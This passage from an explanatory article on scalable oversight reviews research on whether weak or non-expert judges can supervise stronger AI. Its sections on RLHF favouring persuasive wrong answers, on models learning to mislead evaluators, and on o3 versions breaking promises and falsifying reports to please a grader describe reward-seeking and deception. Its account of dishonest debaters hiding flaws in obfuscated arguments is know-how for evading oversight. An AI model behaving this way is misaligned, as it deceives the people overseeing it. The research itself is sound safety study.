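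Organisations can also destroy the independence their raters already have. When Google's raters disagreed, they held meetings to reach a consensus. One rater told the Guardian that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Such a meeting could still correct an honest mistake, but recording both original verdicts would preserve the disagreement, which is a reason to send the answer to an expert.

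### When judges prefer the wrong answer

J is an average over many wrong answers, so it can be positive even if judges accept some kinds of wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose judges reject 5% of right answers, as before. One fifth of the wrong answers are obviously wrong, and judges reject 63% of them. The other four fifths are persuasive, and judges reject only 3% of them. The overall detection rate is still 15%, and J is still 0.10.

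A developer who tested these judges before training would see the same numbers as in the low case. But the judges approve 97% of the persuasive wrong answers and 95% of the right ones, so repeated training favours the persuasive wrong answers.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answers if all errors are equally noticeable | Wrong answers if most errors are persuasive | Approval in the persuasive case |
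|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 17.8% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 19.8% | 95.4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 36% | 95.7% |
| 100 | Almost none | 62% | 96.2% |

At first, training makes the AI more accurate in both cases because it removes the obvious errors. Once those are gone, J is −0.02 and the AI gets steadily less accurate. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only approval would think training was going well.

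In this example, the detection rate falls from 15% to 3% without any change in the judges, so a rate measured before training can become outdated. Developers should therefore test judges on the errors of the model in training, and keep testing them as it changes. The number of rounds isn't a forecast, because real training can change a model's answers much faster than this and developers usually limit how far it can move from the original model.

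Training can favour some wrong answers over right ones even when judges detect most wrong answers. The engineering students rejected 21.1% of right solutions, so training on their verdicts would favour any kind of wrong solution that they rejected less often than that. Suspicious judges can make this more likely, because each right answer they reject lowers the approval rate that a wrong answer has to beat.

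The student experiments contain at least one hint of such a reversal. When answers were short, the working adults in Friedman and colleagues' study rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and nobody had trained the model on those adults' verdicts.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to solve a problem in Python. The researchers trained models with RLHF. For each task, they then asked people to judge answers to 250 questions, written before and after training, without telling them which model had written which answer.

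The evaluators for the reading task were 35 people from the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

The reward during training came from an automatic stand-in for human judgment. One reading experiment used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers. Another used a general reward model based on the preferences of chatbot users. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which approximated how evaluators checked programs.

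| | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong answers approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | – | 18.3 points higher |

(Wen and colleagues calculated the approval of wrong answers only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

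Approval rose by 6.0 points in the task-specific reading experiment, 9.4 in the general one and 14.3 for programs, but the models' accuracy improved little, if at all.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. About half of the answers in the reading task were right, so J is roughly 1 minus twice the error rate. In the task-specific experiment, J fell from about 0.14 to −0.17, which means evaluators ended up approving wrong answers more often than right ones. In the general experiment, J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04.

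In the figures from before training, these people's signal was only slightly stronger than the 0.10 assumed for the statistics learners, even though they were paid more for correct verdicts and rejected over half of the wrong answers. They caught more errors than the learners but also rejected many right answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is far too much to read in three minutes, so their mistakes may have more to do with lack of time than lack of knowledge.

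### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but had little basis for judging whether it was true. The model being trained received only a short opening section of each passage, which for about 86 to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

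Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passages.

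Wen and colleagues indicated that they limited the information by design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that Wen's paper doesn't mention the restriction.

The criticism is convincing against the claim that ordinary RLHF produces effects of this size. A model that can't find the right answer can gain approval only by making its answers more appealing. Once the model and its grader both had the evidence, being right was apparently an easier way to gain approval. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't ask people to judge the new answers. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but didn't repeat that training. The original evaluators did make more mistakes after the model was trained, whatever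 caused it to change.

A grader that never sees the passage is also a fair stand-in for a judge who doesn't know the subject, but the model in training usually lacked that information too, so it poorly represents an AI that outperforms its judge. The most relevant experiment would give the model the full passage and withhold it from the grader. Neither team ran this experiment. Chandna and colleagues changed what the model and the grader could see at the same time.

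They don't dispute the general risk, and they say that deployed models trained on user feedback have already learned to mislead people. They consider user feedback importantly different from feedback given by paid annotators. A pupil who gives a homework answer a thumbs-up is a user, with no guidelines to follow and perhaps no intention of checking the answer. The student detection rates apply most directly to user feedback.

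### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the calculation with persuasive errors, the AI gives the approved kinds of answer more often without representing what its judges like. A capable model could also form beliefs about its grader and act on them, including on questions nobody has rated.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents, teaching one that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and teaching the other the reverse. A model that acts only on what its developers want should be more honest in the first case, while a model that acts only on what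 its grader rewards should be more honest in the second.

Each copy was then given a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
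| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions followed the grader's preferences, but the gap grew from 16 points to 78 in the late version. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. The gap also widened on a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more closely when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from documents.

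The evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also had to implant the beliefs they were testing. Because the grader was automatic, the experiment doesn't show that models learn the preferences of human raters in the same way.

If models learn how their raters judge answers, a rater's misconceptions matter even on questions the rater has never seen. For example, a model that had learned that its raters only run simple tests could write new kinds of faulty programs without having been rewarded for each kind. Human raters are less consistent than an automatic grader, which should make their preferences harder to learn. But the mistakes they share are consistent, so those may be the easiest part to learn.

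## What do scalable oversight proposals require of a weaker judge?

If a model can learn the mistakes its raters share, one remedy is to make the raters' job easier. Most scalable oversight proposals have AI systems do the bulk of the work and leave a person with one smaller decision. That decision varies between proposals, and some versions would be far easier for a beginner than others.

| Proposal | What it leaves to the judge |
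|---|---|
| Debate | Settle the one step that two AI debaters still dispute |
| AI-written critiques | Tell a valid criticism from an invalid one |
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | Handle small subquestions and combine the answers correctly |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Avoid mistakes that form a pattern |
| Partitioned supervision | Say whether the answer lies in one's own field |
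| Human–LLM deliberation | Carry out short checks reliably |

### Debate: from 1,024 steps to one

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

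Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a company's ledger of 1,024 transactions. They agree on the opening balance, but Alice says the closing balance is £48,310 and Bob says she has made a mistake. The judge has no time to add everything up, so Alice must state the balance after transaction 512. The mistake is in the first half if Bob disputes that figure, and in the second half if he accepts it. They then split the half with the mistake in the same way, and so on. If Alice went wrong at transaction 700, the debate runs as follows.

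| Halving | Alice states the balance after transaction | Bob | Transactions still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Accepts | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Disputes | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Accepts | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Disputes | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Accepts | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Accepts | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Accepts | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Disputes | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Accepts | 699–700 |
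| 10 | 699 | Accepts | 700 |

The debaters now agree on the balance before transaction 700 but disagree on the balance after it, so the judge can settle the debate with one addition. With twenty more halvings, the debaters could narrow down an argument of over a billion steps, and the judge would still need only one addition.

Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. They replace the human judge with a program that can run for only a moderate time. If the program judges a single AI's answers, it can settle problems whose right answers come with a proof that is quick to check (the class NP). If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long (the class PSPACE). One example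 is finding the winner of a board game of limited length by considering every possible line of play.

The theorem assumes that the judge gets the last step right and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

A beginner can probably settle the last step of a debate if it is an addition, a textbook quotation or a simple count. For example, a beginner may misread a positive result from a test for a rare disease that flags 5% of healthy people. An honest debater could narrow the dispute to how many healthy people in a group of 1,000 test positive, which most beginners can work out.

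This requirement is harder to meet when the last step of a debate looks wrong to the judge. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may depend on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies including a majority vote among judges, tests to find better judges, and training. A vote wouldn't help if the judges share a misconception.

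They also hope that people can check a step without knowing all the words in it. In their example, the debaters agree on three statements about "functors" and "adjoints", terms from an abstract branch of mathematics, and the judge only has to see that a fourth follows. In Friedman and colleagues' study, working adults had to notice when a conclusion didn't match the analysis above it, and they missed nearly half of the mismatches even at the best answer length. But nobody pointed out the mismatches to them, as an opposing debater would.

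Judges must also decide the whole debate against a debater who loses the disputed step, however convincing that debater's other points were. The rule may feel unnatural, but without it debaters would have to answer every point their opponent raised, and debates could no longer be short.

Debate may help most when the judge lacks information rather than ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results in experiments where AI judges had the same information as the debaters.

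### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the debate about the ledger because he always knew which half contained the mistake. For *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which neither side knows which part contains the mistake, and they called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

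For example, suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors in two and says that neither half contains one. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. Bob therefore knows that Alice is wrong, but not about which half. If exactly one factor lies in the range and Bob has to guess at each of ten halvings, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending with the part that contains it. Otherwise, the debate ends on a true statement and Alice wins.

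Barnes and Christiano also describe how to do this in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks many supporting claims, each of which is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If their answer is wrong, they will probably have several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones are false.

An honest argument can look the same to the judge. It is also long, the opponent also says there must be a flaw somewhere, and nearly every step the judge could check is correct in both cases. The judge would therefore have to rely on very fine differences in confidence. If 1,024 independent steps all have to be right, the judge can be 90% sure of the conclusion only if they are about 99.99% sure of each step. The ChatGPT users who answered logic questions were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so people like them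 would fall far short of this precision.

Flaws in an argument are easier to hide from a judge who knows less. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably 90% sure of something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time, because they rely on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. An argument that can't rely on these has to be longer, which leaves more places to hide a flaw.

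One solution is to have the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates of this kind that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long to write, even if the AI's own version is short.

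### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* responds to the problem by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
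4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.
5. Alice gains points when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she named, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. In a simplified version with one round, she gains 0.1 points if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gets

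0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so hiding the flaw gains her nothing. The paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can hardly exploit, using not too much more computing than she does, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims.

The drawback is that Bob can also give low probabilities to the parts of an honest argument. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. By contrast, if a proof has 100 essential steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the errors could be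 spread so that one step is always wrong.

The method therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, so the guarantee now depends on a corrected definition of stability.) Barnes praised the theory in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in which she first found the problem.

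The judge still has to get the final claim right. In the version the post describes, the judge also has to check in each round whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. This would be hard for anyone who would misread the result of a disease test. Independent evidence makes an argument more stable, but Brown-Cohen and Irving don't know whether a person can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

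In reply to a reader's question, Irving said that a systematic bias in judges could make debate unsafe however well the protocol works. His example was automated safety research, where people like to believe that a new safety scheme will succeed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs.

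### Criticism that the judge has to check

A single AI critic is simpler than a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a model answers a question and then describes a flaw in the answer. A person decides whether the criticism is valid and considers it when judging the answer. Developers can also use these decisions to train a better critic.

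The method assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In one test task, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critic names a wrong digit and its correct value. Suppose the model says that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, and the critic says that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. A judge can confirm this by adding 5 + 9 = 14 and checking that nothing carries over from the column to the right.

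Often the judge needs some knowledge too. In another example, a summary says that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it takes place in a video game. The story mentions "Minecraft Steve", so anyone who knows Minecraft can see that the criticism is right. Someone who has never heard of the game might think the criticism is wrong.

The judge also has to reject false criticism. Saunders and colleagues' critic had to criticize even perfect answers, although a separate score could filter out weak criticisms. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that critics can invent bugs and so lead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided.

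A judge who has a critic's help still has to tell valid criticisms from invalid ones. Suppose a critic finds fault with all of 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong, and describes a real flaw in 15 of the wrong ones. A judge who relies entirely on the critic believes 80% of the valid criticisms and 30% of the invalid ones. On average, this judge rejects 13 or 14 of the 20 wrong answers, a detection rate of about 68%, but also 24 of the 80 right ones. A judge who believed every criticism would reject all 100 answers.

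The evidence that people can do this is mixed. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study labelled claims much more accurately after an AI agent challenged existing labels with evidence, but they were judging claims in their own fields. The machine-learning student who received a correct explanation of overfitting ignored it and lost trust in the chatbot. Students who can't follow the mathematics in a solution would probably also struggle to follow a criticism of it.

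A critic's failure to find flaws in an answer is only weak evidence that there are none. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models could recognise flaws that they didn't mention. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), the judge can also get criticism of the criticism, and so on, which helps only if each level is easier to judge than the one before.

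### Small questions and how they fit together

In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The person can use the improved model to answer a harder question in the same way.

In recursive reward modelling, people first train AI helpers on tasks they can judge themselves, such as checking whether a source supports a sentence. They then use these helpers to evaluate something they couldn't judge alone, such as a long research report. They use the resulting verdicts to train a model that can help with still harder evaluations.

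Beginners could answer many of the small questions, but they would also have to ask the right ones and see how the answers fit together. Most of the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study failed to do this when an AI agent helped them predict which employees would leave. They missed that the agent's stand-in for leaving and its predictions used the same variables. Someone could ask whether the stand-in was reasonable, whether the code ran and whether the predictions were accurate, and get a "yes" each time without finding this flaw.

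Small mistakes can also add up. Three rounds of splitting each question into four produce 64 small questions. If the final answer is right only when all 64 answers are right, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the final answer has a 27% chance. Arguments that combine independent evidence hold up better. Barnes and Christiano think that obfuscated arguments limit amplification as well as debate, because a person can't examine every branch. Any mistake that gets through becomes training data for the model that answers the next round of questions.

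Splitting up a task is more promising when the small questions are about what the person wants. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, designed a system for people who want a website but don't know how to build one. It turns a request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or says they don't care or don't know. The system adjusts the remaining questions based on the answers, then writes a detailed list of requirements.

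Beginners know their own wishes best, so this requires much less of them than judging a proof. But it doesn't show them whether the finished website is secure. The "don't know" option is sensible, though people may not use it. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments could also decline to answer, but they rarely did when they had AI advice.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor labels examples as well as they can, and developers train a stronger model on the labels, hoping it will become more accurate than its supervisor. This could work because the labels may only need to draw out knowledge the stronger model already has, as Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*.

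The supervisor can make many mistakes, as long as the model doesn't learn them. Suppose a student labels 100 statements about statistics as true or false and gets 20 wrong. If the mistakes are random slips, a model that labels every statement correctly matches 80 of the student's labels, and a model could match more only by memorising the slips. But if all 20 mistakes come from believing that a p-value is the chance that the null hypothesis is true, a model that learns the same misconception matches all 100 labels, so training that rewards agreement with the student favours the misconception.

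Learners' mistakes often form patterns. Beginners share well-known misconceptions, and the computing students who judged AI-written programs agreed with one another more than the correctness of the programs could explain. This requirement is therefore the least plausible so far, at least in subjects where people tend to make the same mistakes.

A strong model might still give true answers because it has already learned them, but this depends partly on how easily it can instead learn what its supervisor would say. Højmark and colleagues' results for o3 are discouraging because later versions followed their grader's supposed preferences more closely, although that grader was automatic.

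### Specialists who only rule things out

Yin and colleagues consider a different kind of weak judge, an expert in only one of the several fields that a question spans. This judge can't answer the question alone, but a heart specialist, for example, may still be able to say that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease.

Their method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the option from their field is the answer. The organisers learn the answer if the specialist says yes, but otherwise learn only that one option is wrong. They then check how often the AI avoids the options specialists have ruled out.

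With K options per question, and q as the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoids, the estimate of the AI's accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose specialists rule out one of the four options on each of 300 questions, and the AI avoids that option on 270. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. Each question has three wrong options, so a wrong answer from the AI matches the ruled-out one a third of the time. The AI chose the ruled-out option on 10% of the questions, so it was probably wrong on about 30%.

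This works because the organisers choose the specialists at random. If specialists picked which options to rule out, they might choose the most obviously wrong ones, which the AI would also avoid, so its accuracy would look too high. Ruling out an option gives less information than a full answer. If the AI's accuracy is 70%, the organisers need about 386 ruled-out options to estimate it as precisely as they could with 100 full answers.

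The specialists must recognise when the answer is in their own field. If they wrongly ruled out the correct option in one case in ten, the estimate in this example would fall from 70% to about 64%. Huang and colleagues' specialists made mistakes much more often than that when they checked AI-written reports in their own fields, though a multiple-choice question is a much smaller task. The specialists don't need to see the AI's answer, so it can't sway them the way advice swayed Chen and colleagues' tutors.

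Beginners can't fill this role because they have no field of their own. The method suits an organisation with many narrow experts. It estimates how often an AI is right overall but doesn't show which of its other answers are wrong. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, so the specialists' partial knowledge can help improve AI as well as measure it.

### People who make mistakes while checking

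Most of the theory behind debate treats the judge's final decision as correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for a person who sometimes makes mistakes when carrying out a check.

The person reviews one fixed claim, such as an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. In each round, the person chooses a check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries it out. For example, they might pick a speaker at random and check the times of her two sessions against the original records. They accept the claim once enough checks pass, and reject it if a check fails or the rounds run out first.

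Three numbers determine the guarantees. A false claim passes a correctly executed check with a probability of at most q. The person executes each check correctly with a probability of at least c. When the claim is true, an honest AI supplies adequate details with a probability of at least a. If these numbers are the same in each of n rounds, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

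chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ.

Under the first bound, a check exposes a false claim only if the person carries it out correctly and the check can reveal the problem. Under the second, a true claim passes if nothing goes wrong in any round. More rounds therefore make it harder for false claims to pass, but also give true claims more chances to fail.

One check with a known q tests whether an AI has correctly multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices). The person multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so q is 0.5. With five checks and an a of 0.99, the guarantees are as follows.

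| Checks executed correctly (c) | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 56.2% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 22.6% |

These are worst-case limits. A person who makes mistakes might do better, because a botched check of a true claim can still pass by luck. The table still shows how reliable the person has to be. If they get one check in ten wrong, the method stops at least 95% of false claims (to the nearest percentage point) but is guaranteed to accept only a little over half of the true ones.

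A check must also cover enough of the claim. For a schedule with 100 requirements, one of which may fail, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who is right 90% of the time needs more than 300 random checks to keep false acceptances below 5%. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200. Random checks save time only when each has a good chance of exposing a false claim, as the matrix check does.

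Learners can probably compare two times in a schedule almost without error. But c has to hold at every point in the review, even if the AI words its answers to make the check harder. An average success rate, even one as high as the engineering students' 92% detection rate, doesn't guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people can perform such checks reliably enough.

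### What laboratories use

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Some may use them without saying so, since laboratories don't publish everything they do. Much of the research on debate and critiques comes from two of these laboratories, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

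People at these laboratories already approve much of the work that AI does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task from start to finish while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

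They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Debate and the other proposals mainly address difficulty. A person may need only a minute to judge a debate about one answer, but someone still has to do this for every answer or train a model to do it instead. One OpenAI researcher wrote that staff now had little choice but to have another copy of the model read the first one's output. This resembles AI-written criticism, except that there may be nobody to check whether the criticism is valid.

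Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling the work instead. Independent auditors would pick an important experiment or change and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as a student defends a thesis. If the team couldn't show that it understood the work, development that depended on that work would stop until the team could. Bodkin and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin's programming trial as a reason to think that people who work with AI may be losing this unaided understanding.

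## How well have non-expert judges done in oversight experiments?

Non-expert judges have gained the most from AI help when they didn't have access to a text or the time to read it. Results have been weaker and less consistent when the judges, like students, lacked knowledge of the subject.

### Ten people and an unreliable chatbot

In the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, five people answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Five others answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 four-option questions with a chatbot's help and then another 100 alone. The researchers excluded two participants from the figures for people because those two did too well alone.

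| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot clearly did better than they did without it, and better than the chatbot did alone. However, they saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. Someone overseeing a system that outperforms every expert would not get that feedback.

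Participants thought cross-examining the chatbot had helped. For example, they asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions to check whether its answers were consistent.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. Participants were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one turn, but this is weak evidence by itself because people probably talk longer about harder questions.

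A rough calculation supports the explanation, though. Someone who knows 42.9% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 57.2%, as participants did alone. If they instead copy a chatbot that is right 57.2% of the time, they score

0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 0.756,

or 75.6%, almost exactly what participants achieved. The match is partly luck, because the chatbot was probably worse on questions that people found hard. For the timed reading, the same calculation gives 72%, which is well below the actual 76.8%. Participants there had another way to check the chatbot: they could ask it for a quotation and look for the quotation in the story.

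Copying the chatbot when in doubt works only while people know things the chatbot doesn't, so it would add nothing to the oversight of an AI that knows everything its overseer knows.

### Judges who couldn't read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate on hard questions about science-fiction stories. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. The two debaters had the whole story and argued for different answers. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine.

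The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer. They assigned the adviser the right answer half of the time, so a judge who believed every adviser would score 50%. Judges could question the adviser for as long as they liked, but doing so slightly lowered their score.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Since they knew nothing about the stories beforehand, they would have scored about 50% without help. In the debates, they saw on average only 3.5% of the story.

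Advisers who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never got the decisive evidence from the adviser. In a debate, the opposing debater can present that evidence without being asked.

The success of debate still depended on the honest debater's skill. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't made good use of the available evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent that mistake.

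When GPT-4 replaced the debaters and advisers, judges were about equally accurate with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, and judges were not fooled by 87% of its attempts. So while AI is bad at deception, relying on a single adviser may look safer than it is.

Earlier experiments on the same kind of question found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. Khan and colleagues (2024) later had more success using AI debaters and both human and AI judges. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

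### Missing information or missing understanding?

These judges lacked information, which is a different problem from the one most learners have. Suppose two debaters disagree about why a passenger left a spaceship. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess, but if one debater quotes "he could no longer pay the fare", anyone who reads English can see that this supports the debater's answer.

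Suppose the debaters disagree about what a p-value of 0.03 means. The honest debater quotes a textbook, which defines it as the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The dishonest debater replies that this is just a careful way to say there is a 3% chance of no effect. The genuine quotation gives a beginner all the relevant information, but they may still side with the dishonest debater because they don't understand p-values well enough to tell the two statements apart.

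Kenton and colleagues showed that much of the judges' problem was missing information. They used AI models as judges and gave some of them the full text instead of a debate about it. Every model, even the weakest, did best with the text, so the judges could evidently understand it.

The learners in Li and colleagues' statistics lesson reported few of the chatbot's errors, even though they could consult a textbook and a search engine. They didn't always look things up, so the comparison isn't exact, but access to the right information didn't make them good judges.

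This is the main reason not to assume that a beginner with two debaters would reach 84%. Debates about a hidden text show that an opponent can bring out evidence a single adviser would hide, but not that the judge could weigh an unfamiliar argument. A good debater might explain the p-value well enough for the beginner to see the difference, but the debate would then have to teach the beginner as well as bring out evidence.

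Real overseers will often lack both knowledge of the source material and the skill to evaluate it. Someone who reviews an AI's medical research, for example, hasn't read the thousand papers behind it, and couldn't evaluate all of their methods if they had.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put judges in a position closer to the learner's. They recruited people online to judge pairs of statements about technologies such as nuclear fusion and exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. For example, judges had to decide whether in 2022 the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale machine or the first public petascale one, which would be a thousand times slower.

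Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the adviser. Nobody could look anything up, and the software didn't verify the debaters' evidence. The study included 507 people, with 92 in the main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
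|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong answers that people corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers that people abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028), and the change after consultancy wasn't. But the debate group started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. It also ended at only 57.6% on two-option questions. With 92 people, that isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing.

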